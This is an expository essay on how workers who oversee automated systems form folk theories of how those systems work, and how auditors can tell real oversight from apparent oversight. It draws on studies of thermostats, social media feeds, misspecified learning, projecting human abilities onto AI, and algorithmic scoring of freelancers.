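# Folk theories among workers who oversee automated systems, and how to tell real oversight from apparent oversight

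## Folk theories, oversight and what has to be judged

Many organisations that automate a decision keep a person to check the results. That person might approve a loan that software recommends, read a scan that it flagged, or sign off the marks that a language model gave to exam scripts. An overseer is a worker whose job includes checking, approving, correcting or stopping an automated system's outputs. Overseers seldom get a full account of how the system works, so they put one together from the cases they see and what colleagues tell them. Researchers call such an account a folk theory.

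In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve experienced graders 82 student answers that an AI model had already marked, a sample solution, and 20 minutes to find any wrong marks, which is less than fifteen seconds an answer. Most began by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's, but found that they could not check every answer that way. In retrospect, they preferred to check only answers with zero or full marks and answers unlike any of the others, because they expected the AI to do worse on these.

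That expectation may be right, but the graders had hardly ever used AI for marking and had little evidence for it. If the model's mistakes are mostly among the middling marks, because it gives credit for the right vocabulary in a muddled argument, a tutor who follows the plan will work hard, correct a few marks and miss most of the errors. Faas and colleagues collected opinions and paper prototypes to find ideas for better interfaces, so their study has no count of the errors that graders found. An auditor who must decide whether the university can rely on this tutor needs that count to work out her catch rate, the share of the model's errors that she finds.

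The tutor could fail in two ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard description of this bias, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is most likely with systems that are usually right, because it is then rational to attend to other things. She could also fail while paying full attention, because she is wrong about what information the model uses or how it combines that information. Such a structural error is worse than slightly misjudging the size of an effect she knows about. If she thinks the model's output depends on the argument when it actually depends on a count of key terms, she will look carefully in the wrong places, and urging her to concentrate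 would do little to help.

### The thermostat as a valve

A wrong theory can survive for years because it works. The best-known example is the home thermostat. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, by the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986), describes two folk theories of how it works. On the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold the room at the setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not hotter. On the valve theory, the dial works like the control on a gas burner or a car's accelerator, so turning it further produces more heat per minute. Heating engineers call the first theory simplified but essentially correct, and the second wrong. The valve theory's error is structural, since it treats a target temperature as a rate of heating.

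In Kempton's term "folk theory", "folk" means that a social group shares the theory and that people get it from everyday experience or from each other. "Theory" means that it uses abstractions that carry over to similar situations, allow predictions and guide what people do. Bill, one of Kempton's informants, said he was ignorant about thermostats but then explained a complete valve theory, comparing the thermostat to an accelerator pedal and giving a rule for balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out.

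Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of the twelve people he interviewed closely about heating, two held the theory in full and at least three more held part of it. He also drew on unpublished data on 43 American students and a Welsh study in which 62% of respondents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. The samples are small and the estimate is rough. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, also found people with distinct and inaccurate models of their heating, though Kempton's categories other than the feedback theory fitted less clearly.

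More important here, the valve theory often served people well even though it is wrong. Valve theorists turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. This makes sense in many real houses, where draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold, though a perfect thermostat would make it unnecessary. When they come home to a cold house, they turn the dial up high for a while, and this does bring comfort sooner, because clothes, walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. Valve theorists also correctly expect lower settings to burn less fuel. By contrast, one woman told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing. But the valve theory leads people to adjust the dial more than they need to, and to waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down.

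It is also hard to correct. When Bill was pressed to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night, he worked out a partial feedback theory on the spot and treated that furnace as a special, more sophisticated device. Seven months later he said he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before.

Suppose Bill had to check the thermostat rather than just use it, and a stuck switch kept the furnace running all night. This is plainly a fault under the feedback theory, but under the valve theory a fixed setting is supposed to deliver steady heat, so Bill might notice nothing until the house became uncomfortable. Kempton warned that a theory useful for designing thermostats is not necessarily a good one for using them. By the same reasoning, a theory good enough for using a system may be a poor one for checking it.

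In the 2010s researchers applied the idea to social media feeds, whose ranking rules the companies keep secret. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that an algorithm filtered their feed. When a friend's post didn't appear, these users thought they had scrolled too fast or that the friend had left them out. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) identified ten folk theories of the feed from interviews with 40 users, who used the theories to make plans. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), interviewed 28 people and stated explicitly the standard that Kempton had applied to heating, that a folk theory is "good enough" for its owner if it helps her reach her goals, whether or not anyone could show it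 to be correct. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, points out that when a platform changes, a theory that worked last month may mislead its owner without any sign to her that it is wrong.

The same literature also uses a related term, "mental model", which DeVito and colleagues treat as a functional blueprint of how someone thinks a system works. A folk theory is looser and broader, and may include beliefs about the aims of the company behind the system. In practice, an overseer's beliefs usually have elements of both.

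### Three kinds of knowledge

When an overseer tells an auditor that she knows the system, she could mean that she knows what information it uses and how it combines that information, what it will output for a given case, or when its output will be wrong. Interviewers easily take one kind of knowledge as evidence of the others.

People can predict an algorithm's behavior well without understanding how it works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told how it worked. After some practice with feedback, participants had to say which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Participants who could describe the algorithm exactly averaged 97.5%. Good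 predictors, however, often misunderstood the algorithm: 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a theory that matched it poorly or not at all. One woman always chose the shorter post and got 87% right, but her algorithm took a post's likes, subtracted twenty times its retweets and divided the result by its views. Two others predicted almost perfectly by placing 15-to-17-day-old posts lower, when the algorithm was counting first-person pronouns.

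They succeeded because, in that collection of posts, the feature they watched happened to correlate with the feature the algorithm used. The design also made the task easier by pairing posts from the far ends of the ranking, where a rough proxy works better than it does on close calls. An overseer whose theory rests on such a correlation will look competent while it holds, but she will misjudge the cases where it fails, and these may well be the unusual cases that an organisation most wants a person to check.

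Predicting what a system will do is different from knowing when it is wrong. The tutor may foresee that the model will give an answer seven out of ten without knowing whether seven is the right mark. Popowski and colleagues did not test error detection, but they suggest that it often requires an understanding of a system's internals. That may be so, but an experienced physician can also recognise a wrong diagnosis from the patient in front of her without knowing how the software reached it. Sterz and colleagues count such subject expertise among the things that help oversight. It does not help when the file contains nothing that would reveal the error.

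*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) makes the last point precise. It describes the world at any instant as a triple (s_e, s_h, s_a) of the states of the environment, the human operator and the automated system. The operator's state, s_h, includes everything she has to go on at that moment, so she can tell two situations apart only if s_h differs between them. The paper gives the example of a driver whose warning light for brake fluid is unreliable. When the light is off, she can't tell whether there is enough fluid or whether the fluid is low and the light is broken. Similarly, if an overseer would have the same screen and the same file whether an output was right or wrong, she can't tell which it is, however careful she is.

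Moses and Shamo accept that nobody can know everything a complex system might do. They ask for knowledge that is sound, meaning that what the operator thinks she knows is true, and adequate, meaning that she can always tell when the system is misbehaving. Most real overseers could not promise to always notice, but adequacy is the right aim, and it is the third kind of knowledge. Moses and Shamo add that operators who start with correct training may pick up false beliefs through repeated use, so even long experience does not guarantee soundness.

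### Overseers and the workers whom algorithms score

Much of the best evidence on folk theories at work comes from people whom an algorithm scores or ranks, such as the freelancers Hatim Rahman studied on an online platform, rather than from overseers. These workers often face opaque evaluation, in which the criteria are hidden from them or change without notice.

Scored workers and overseers use theories for different purposes. A freelancer wants to know what will raise her score, so a theory that helps her do that is good enough even if the score is unfair or mistaken. An overseer has to recognise the mistaken scores. Auditors can therefore learn a great deal from studies of scored workers about how people build theories when a system's workings are secret, and why they hold on to them. But auditors can't use these studies to estimate what share of mistakes overseers catch, because nobody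 asked the workers to look for mistakes.

Some workers oversee one automated system while being monitored by another. A claims handler may check an algorithm's recommendations all day while her employer's software counts how many she clears per hour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. A handler in that position needs a theory about how the claims system works and another about how much time she can spend checking without hurting her own score. Her theory about the score may determine how often she acts on what she believes about the claims system.

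### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, is what they call a pseudo-option.
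- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both fill posts with the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings may find that the two aims conflict.

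A folk theory substitutes for epistemic access, or for much of it, but the other conditions still affect how useful the theory is. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override (a decision not to follow the system's output) may let a doubtful output stand if she thinks she could not justify changing it. An overseer who works by feel, from a theory she has never put into words, would be especially likely to do this.

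They hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, though they warn against reading this as a legal definition. This is awkward for employers, because a named overseer who had no way of knowing that an output was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through, whatever her job description says.

The four conditions are deliberately loose. How much knowledge counts as "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much effectiveness is enough. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by its results, meaning whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An auditor can use results to judge whether the oversight works and the four conditions to help explain why if it doesn't.

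Apparent oversight has the visible signs of control (a named person, reviews, overrides) but does not reliably catch the system's errors. Gaube and colleagues describe one form of it as an illusion of human control, where people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. The form that folk theories produce is harder to see, because the overseer may have real authority and use it. If 8 of the 82 marks in the tutor example are wrong, and she corrects two of them but also changes four correct marks to wrong ones, she has caught 25% of the errors and raised the number of wrong marks from eight to ten. She would still look like an active overseer, because the log would list all six changes as corrections.

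Nothing in that log would alert a manager, or a regulator checking that the university had met a legal duty to provide oversight. Anyone judging the arrangement therefore needs other evidence, and the order of collecting it matters. Evidence about the job comes first: what the overseer sees, how long she has, what she may change and what her employer rewards. If she cannot act on an error, her beliefs about the system hardly matter yet. Her beliefs come next, in enough detail to show where they differ from how the system works, because those differences indicate where to look for errors she would miss. A test of error-catching can then include such cases instead of relying on those that occur in an ordinary week. The choice of repair depends on the test results, since training will not help an overseer whose screen lacks the relevant fact, and someone with only fifteen seconds will not benefit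 from a better screen. The auditor can decide whether to rely on the oversight, and for which kinds of error, only after these steps.

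## How experience produces plausible but wrong theories

People are fairly good at learning patterns from cases. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, showed participants records of imaginary machines, each with two lights and a sound. Participants took notes and later predicted the sound from the lights, using only their notes. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 81% for perfect use of the records.

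The average doesn't show how much people disagreed. Two people who had studied the same records made opposite predictions 28% of the time. Where both mistakes were possible, 24% of the time people ignored a light that mattered, and 20% of the time they relied on one that didn't. Wrong theories failed mostly on the combinations of lights for which the records gave weaker evidence. People who held these theories were 19 percentage points more likely to make the best prediction on the combinations with the strongest evidence.

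That was a clean task, with three variables and no deadline or colleagues. An overseer's job adds several ways of going wrong.

### When inputs move together

Suppose a system scores households by this rule, which the worker who checks the scores has never seen:

score = 2 × adults − 1 × children

In the usual cases, families with more children also have more adults, such as grandparents or grown-up siblings. Each extra child comes with 0.8 more adults on average. When the worker compares a household with another that has one more child, the extra child lowers the score by 1, but the extra adults raise it by 1.6. She sees the score rise by an average of 0.6 per child and concludes that children raise the score.

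Her rule works well. A household with one adult and one child scores 1, and she adds 0.6 for each further child, so she expects 3.4 for a household with five children. Such households have about 4.2 adults on average, and their average score is 3.4. Then she gets a file with one adult and five children. Her rule still predicts 3.4, but the system doubles the number of adults and subtracts the number of children, which gives 2 − 5 = −3.

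This is a structural error, because she has the direction of the effect wrong. (A real risk score for child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also gives the number of children a negative weight.) Because of this error, she may mistake the −3 for a fault and override a correct output. If a bug made the system give this family 3.4, she would approve it.

Seeing more ordinary cases makes this worse, if anything. After fifty households she thinks each child adds about 0.6, and after five thousand she is sure of it. Scores do rise by about that much per child across ordinary households, but that isn't the weight the system gives each child. To find the true weight, she would have to compare households with the same number of adults, where each extra child lowers the score by 1.

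If the numbers of adults and children were perfectly correlated, there would be no such households to compare, and even a worker who suspected that adults mattered couldn't tell whether they did. Weights of 2 for adults and −1 for children would fit her cases, but so would 1 and −0.2, or 0 and 0.6, once she added a suitable constant. The participants in Popowski and colleagues' experiment who predicted an algorithm well by watching the wrong feature were in much the same position.

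### The best-fitting wrong theory

Economists say that someone who never considers the true explanation has a misspecified model of the world, and they have worked out what she comes to believe as she keeps learning. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and an observer who is convinced that its chance of heads must be 25%, 30%, 60% or 90%. She updates her beliefs correctly after every toss, and with enough tosses she becomes certain that the chance is 60%, the option closest to the truth. If she starts out thinking all four equally likely and the first hundred tosses split evenly, she should already think 60% almost 800 times as likely as 30%. More tosses will never bring her to 50%, because she ruled it out before she began.

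An overseer also makes decisions, and these affect what she sees next. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, deal with this case. The name joins Nash equilibrium, from game theory, to the statistician Berk, who showed in 1966 where beliefs settle when the truth is not among the options. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a resting point at which two things hold. The person's way of acting is the best one given her beliefs, and her beliefs are the closest fit, among the theories she considers possible, to the results that this way of acting produces. For one person deciding alone, the misfit of a theory θ is

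K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) · σ(x | s) · E[ ln( Q(Y | s, x) / Q_θ(Y | s, x) ) ]

with the sum running over every s and x. Here s is what she sees before deciding and p(s) is how often she sees it. Her action is x, and σ(x | s) is how often she takes it when she sees s. Y is what happens next, Q gives its true probabilities and Q_θ the probabilities according to her theory. The E[…] term is an average over what really happens, and it measures how much worse her theory predicts the results than the truth would. K is zero if the theory gets the probabilities right for everything she meets. In equilibrium she believes only theories with the smallest K.

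If the household worker assumes that the score is a constant plus some amount per child, with ordinary random noise, then minimising K means choosing the line with the smallest average squared error. That line is 0.4 + 0.6 × children, which is the rule she found. K is not zero for this line, because households with the same number of children get different scores depending on their adults. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the definition requires only the smallest available misfit, which can still be large enough that the person's own feedback contradicts her theory. She doesn't notice, because she compares her theory only with others of the same type.

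Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle. Someone who watches a fair coin and believes the chance of heads must be either 25% or 75% will forever swing between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other.

People's own actions can also produce the evidence that misleads them. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are unrelated, so a poor one is usually followed by a better one and a good one by a worse one. An instructor who doesn't allow for this will conclude that criticism helps and praise does harm, and will criticise too much. Similarly, an overseer who complains to the vendor after every unusually bad week will think complaining works, because the next week is usually better anyway.

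Some wrong theories are harmless to the person who holds them. In another of the examples, a worker's tax rate rises with his income, but he believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If he estimates that rate from how his tax changes with his income, he ends up working exactly the right amount. If he uses his average rate instead, he works too much. Either way, he would be poor at estimating the tax bill of someone who earns three times as much.

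### Details that nobody records

*Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2009) offers an explanation for why the household worker wouldn't think of the adults. In its model, a person predicts an outcome from two factors. The person always notices one factor, but notices the other only if they already think it likely enough to matter, given how busy they are. They can't later recall what they didn't notice.

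In Schwartzstein's example, a student wants to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone he meets is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, whatever their occupation. Of every 100 encounters, 65 are with non-professors (40 during recreation and 25 at work) and 35 are with professors (10 during recreation and 25 at work). If he notices occupations but not settings, he will find that 40 of 65 non-professors (62%) were friendly, but only 10 of 35 professors (29%), and he becomes convinced that professors are unfriendly. Since occupation seems to explain the difference, he has no reason to start noting settings, and he can't discover his mistake by thinking back over encounters whose settings he never noted.

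Schwartzstein compares this to a patient who can't tell the doctor whether her headaches are worse after certain foods, because she never suspected an allergy. Asking overseers to reflect on past cases may therefore be of little use to an auditor. The overseers need to have the old files in front of them, including the columns they didn't read.

In the model, people are more likely to keep ignoring a factor if they had little reason to suspect it at the start, or if they are busy or poorly motivated. Schwartzstein also considers a person whose attention varies, so that he sometimes notices the neglected factor by chance. This person eventually learns, but how quickly depends on how hard it is to explain what he sees without that factor, not on how wrong he is. In the household example, if the number of adults were more closely correlated with the number of children, the scores would lie closer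 to the worker's line and less would puzzle her. She would still be wrong by 1.6 points per child, but would take longer to find out.

Experts do this too. Fréchette and colleagues cite experienced Indonesian seaweed farmers who produced less than they could have because they ignored the size of the pods they planted.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Selective feedback means learning the outcomes of only some cases, often because one's own decisions determine which outcomes one sees. Suppose an overseer at an insurance company handles 1,000 claims. The system flags 200 as possible fraud, and she sends all of these to investigators. She also sends them 50 claims that the system passed, mostly large ones, because she believes the system is bad at detecting fraud in large claims. The company pays the other 750 without further checks. Assume that the investigators always find the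 truth.

| What happens to the claim | Claims | Fraudulent | Does she learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags it and investigators check it | 200 | 120 | Yes |
| The system passes it but she sends it to investigators | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| The system passes it and the company pays | 750 | 90 | No |

The system missed 105 frauds, and she caught 15 of them, or 14%. She doesn't know about the other 90, so the results look excellent to her. The system's flags are right 60% of the time, her theory about large claims has led her to 15 frauds, and she has caught every fraud that she knows the system missed. If most of the other 90 are small claims, her theory is also wrong about where the system is weak, and nothing she sees will correct it. Her records would be the same whether the company had paid no fraudulent claims or 300.

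The formula for K has the same property. If she never takes an action on a given kind of case, σ(x | s) is zero for that action, so its term drops out and the results she would have seen don't affect which theories fit. Economists earlier called this kind of resting point a self-confirming equilibrium, in which a person's beliefs agree with everything she meets but may be wrong about situations she never reaches. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this can happen to someone who considered the true explanation but lacks the data.

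To correct their theories, the household worker needs a new idea and the claims overseer needs outcomes from claims she would have let through. If investigators checked 50 of the 750 claims at random, they would find about six frauds, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 500.

### Updates, hearsay and odd cases

The learners in Esponda and Pouzo's model assume that the world they are learning about stays the same, but software changes. If the vendor of the household system reduces the weight on adults from 2 to 1, the score in ordinary cases falls by 0.2 with each extra child instead of rising by 0.6. A worker who has seen 500 households under the old rule and 100 under the new one, and counts them equally, would estimate that each child adds about 0.47. She would have to see 1,500 households under the new rule to bring that estimate down to zero. If she knew the date of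 the update, she could discard the old cases and start again.

New overseers often hear a theory before they have any cases of their own. These first impressions tend to last. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received data gradually, and the theories they formed from only some of the variables still influenced their final ones. In another experiment, two groups with the same data but different stories about it made different choices.

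Repetition can also strengthen a wrong theory. Fréchette and colleagues borrow the example of an estate agent who reads in the newspaper that house prices will rise, then hears it from a colleague who read the same article. If he is naive, he counts this as new evidence. Suppose that three colleagues tell a new overseer that children raise the score, and that one independent report should double the odds she gives this claim. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by eight, but if all three colleagues learned it from the same trainer, she should only double them.

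Even ten workers who had never spoken to each other would all arrive at 0.6 per child, because they all see the same mix of households. If an auditor finds that the whole office agrees about how the system works, that agreement reflects the office's cases and conversations and is only weak evidence about the system.

For a family with one adult and five children, the worker's rule is out by 6.4 points. This should make her doubt the rule, but she can blame a typing error or suppose that the system found something in the notes, much as Kempton's informant Bill decided that his parents' furnace was a special device. If only one household in 500 looks like this, she will meet so few that she can explain each one separately.

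Experiments have found that feedback can fail to correct a wrong theory. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) studied base-rate neglect, which means judging by a signal without allowing for how common the thing is. If 10% of claims are fraudulent and a system classifies 80% of both honest and fraudulent claims correctly, a flagged claim has a 31% chance of being fraudulent, but someone who neglects the base rate will say 80%. The experimenters compared people who could make this kind of mistake with a control group whose task ruled it out but gave equally useful feedback. In a 2020 version of the paper, Esponda and colleagues report that after 200 rounds the first group's beliefs were still further from the correct answer than the control group's. They suggest that an incorrect mental model makes people confident in their first answers, so they pay less attention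 to the feedback.

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, ask which mistakes people eventually notice. In their account, an error can last if the evidence against it lies in information the person considers irrelevant, but she will discover it if the information she considers relevant doesn't fit her theory. The worker could therefore notice that the household rule is wrong, since she does watch children and scores. A run of single parents with large families and very low scores would probably make her think again, but two or three scattered over a year might not.

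Experience can correct a wrong theory, but only under demanding conditions. The overseer must regard the true explanation as possible and look at the factors in it. She must see results whichever way she decides, and the system must stay the same for long enough that she can learn from them. She must also meet diagnostic cases, in which the system's output differs from what her theory predicts. She can learn more from one such case, such as a household with one adult and five children, than from thousands of ordinary households, provided that she doesn't explain it away. An auditor needs the same kind of cases to test her beliefs.

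### Expecting a machine to find hard what people find hard

An overseer who has seen few cases may base her expectations of a system on what she knows about people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, while people averaged 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

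Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For each 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 points for a person. People therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Estimates for ChatGPT seem to have fallen less partly because people believed machines are better at mathematics in general. Among those who estimated a person's chances, the most optimistic tenth lowered their estimates almost as little, by 3.5 points.

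Participants also learned from ChatGPT's results as they would from a pupil's. When told that ChatGPT had solved one problem, they raised their estimates of how it would do on a different problem, and raised them more if the first problem was hard. When told that it had failed, they lowered their estimates more if the first problem was easy. This makes sense if a single ability produces all the answers, as teachers and test designers usually assume about people.

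In a further experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to hand a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. A person succeeded on 78% of grade-school problems and 23% of high-school problems, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for high-school problems. When the experimenters presented the AI as an assistant called Morgan, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented it as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% chose the best policy.

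The evidence for that last improvement is weaker than it looks. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not make the best policy more common. The experimenters had not told these participants which problems were at which school level, and Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of them misjudged which problems people find hard.

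They explain the all-or-nothing choices with a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Someone who projects completely will reason that an AI that beats people at hard problems must have more ability than they do, and so must also beat them at easy ones. For her, using the AI for only one type of problem is never an equilibrium, even when it is the best policy. Not using the AI at all is always an equilibrium, because she then sees no results that could change her mind.

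People also judge a machine by how human its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real failures by Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually gave useful answers. All the failures were equally useless, but some rested on a misunderstanding that a reasonable person might have had. In their example, a parent asks which car seat to buy, and a reply about where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than one about the best brand of baby food. The stranger failures lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the stranger failures chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones. An overseer with the same habit may react strongly to absurd outputs and be too forgiving of errors a colleague might make.

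Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. They trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. It predicted that people revise 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

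Such generalisations can make a more capable system worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees that the first can do only arithmetic will use it for nothing else. If she concludes that the second is good at all mathematics, she will also give it single-variable calculus problems and get wrong answers.

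To see whether this happens with real models, they tested how well eight of them matched the beliefs that people would form after seeing one answer. GPT-4 matched best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, though the best model scored only 0.392. The beliefs also came from the trained predictor, not from people using GPT-4. The result is a warning that a stronger model can produce false confidence, but not a good measure of how much.

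All these models are now old, and current ones would solve nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems. The findings about people may last longer, though Vafa and colleagues expected people might generalise differently as they became more familiar with language models, and recommended repeating the survey over time. The habit of trusting a model on easy problems because it solves hard ones may even do more harm as models get stronger. Each time an overseer sees a model solve a problem she couldn't, she has another reason not to check the easy cases.

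### Job features that make wrong theories likely

An auditor can look for most of the causes before interviewing anyone. Wrong theories are more likely in a job with these features:

- Some of the system's inputs usually rise and fall together, so ordinary cases can't separate their effects.
- The overseer's screen leaves out information that the system uses, or puts it where a busy person won't look.
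- Unusual cases are rare, or go to a specialist team, so she seldom meets one that would upset her theory.
- She learns outcomes only for cases on which she acted, and nobody checks a random sample of the rest.
- The vendor changes the system without telling overseers what changed and when.
- New staff learn how the system works from one trainer or from each other, with no documentation to compare.
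- There is no shared record of surprising outputs, so nobody sees that ten separate oddities have the same cause.
- Caseloads leave no time to look at details that she doesn't already think important.
- The system has a name and a conversational manner, or does work that people also do, which encourages her to judge it as she would a colleague.

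## How workers respond to scores they cannot understand

The household worker and the claims overseer wanted to know how a system judges other people. When a system scores the workers themselves, they have a more urgent reason to form a theory of how it works, because their next job may depend on the score. Sociologists say people show reactivity when they change their behaviour because they are being measured or evaluated.

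Much of the research on reactivity concerns evaluations with open criteria. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, for example, studied American law schools and the published rankings that compare them. A dean who knows that a ranking counts new students' test scores can offer scholarships to applicants with high scores and later see whether the school has moved up. This may be a poor use of the money, and she may resent it, but she is right about what the ranking counts. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) summarizes this research as showing that people experience such evaluations as a form of control because they try to match the criteria to win resources, recognition and opportunities.

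If the ranking's publisher hid the criteria, the dean would be under the same pressure but wouldn't know how to improve the school's rank. Hatim Rahman, an organisations researcher at Northwestern University, studied what people do in that position.

### A platform that hid its formula

For more than three years, Rahman studied a large online market for skilled freelancers, which he calls TalentFinder. He registered as a user, interviewed people and collected archival data. According to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, he spoke to clients as well as freelancers, and read the company's messages and its discussion forums. He later published the research as a book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024). Katalinić (2025), in a review with the same title, reports 118 interviews.

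When Rahman joined, freelancers could see roughly how the platform rated them. Clients scored each finished project, and scores on more valuable projects counted for more. In its simplest form, such a rule would be

rating = Σ (project value × stars) / Σ (project value)

A freelancer who earned five stars on a $900 project and four on a $100 project would have a rating of 4.9. She could work out that five stars on a new $1,000 project would raise it to 4.95.

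In *Decoding AI's Grip on the Workforce*, an interview with Thinkers50, Rahman says labour platforms copied the star ratings that helped strangers on eBay decide whether to trust a seller. Workers and outsiders soon learned to manipulate the ratings. At TalentFinder, nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, so the ratings no longer helped clients choose between freelancers or helped the platform suggest matches. The company therefore replaced its open formula with a hidden one, which gave far fewer people the highest scores. Rahman accepts that platforms had a reason to do this, but thinks they went too far.

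Under the new formula, some freelancers' ratings rose at the end of a project, some didn't move, and some fell even though the freelancer could find nothing wrong with the project. Freelancers formed theories about why, but had great difficulty confirming them. Suppose a freelancer thinks that daily progress reports raise her score. If her score goes up on one project where she sends them and down on the next, she may be wrong, or the platform may have changed the formula in between. If a colleague sends them and his score doesn't move, she may be wrong, or the formula may work differently for him. Neither result forces her to give up the theory. Rahman, writing for the Marxist Sociology blog, describes both obstacles. Freelancers also had nobody to ask, because the platform offered no appeal and no further explanation.

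The platform could also change the evidence. In *Hatim Rahman's “Inside the Invisible Cage”*, a commentary on one page of his book, Rahman (2024) quotes terms of service that let the company remove any feedback "inconsistent with the business interests of TalentFinder". None of the people he interviewed indicated that they had read these terms.

In his dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) used the term "superstitious reactivity" for how people adapt to a score when they can never verify whether or how their actions affect it. Their theories about the score may still be correct. If a freelancer sends daily reports to raise their score, the reports may well please clients, who then leave better ratings. But the freelancer could easily have seen the same results if the reports had done nothing.

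Such beliefs could spread through chance and selective reporting. Vertesi (2025), in *The Future of Work Under Platform Capitalism*, a review of Rahman's book and two others, notes that TalentFinder's workers used online forums to exchange information and speculate about the algorithms. Suppose that scores rise after half of all projects regardless of what freelancers do, and that 1,000 freelancers each try a useless tactic on three projects. About 125 of them will see three rises in a row. If those 125 post about the tactic and the others don't, a newcomer will find 125 success stories and no failures, and might reasonably conclude that the tactic works.

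These beliefs can cost workers money. Some freelancers in Rahman's study were willing to cut their hourly rates or work for free to secure high ratings. A freelancer who charges $40 an hour and adds two free hours to every project would give up $80 per project without being able to check whether it helps.

Rahman's phrase "invisible cage" describes a form of control in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or changes to them. It plays on the older image of the iron cage, where workers can at least look up the rules. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) explains the iron cage as the rigid, dehumanised workplace that bureaucratic rules can create.

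Vertesi points out that the algorithm was a black box to Rahman too, so his study can show that freelancers were unable to verify their theories, but not how many of the theories were wrong. People outside a company also can't be sure that an algorithm is responsible for what they see. Another book Vertesi reviews describes AllDone, a start-up whose matching "algorithm" was a team of people in the Philippines. Even an outsider who carefully worked out which inputs mattered most to the matching would have been wrong to attribute it to software.

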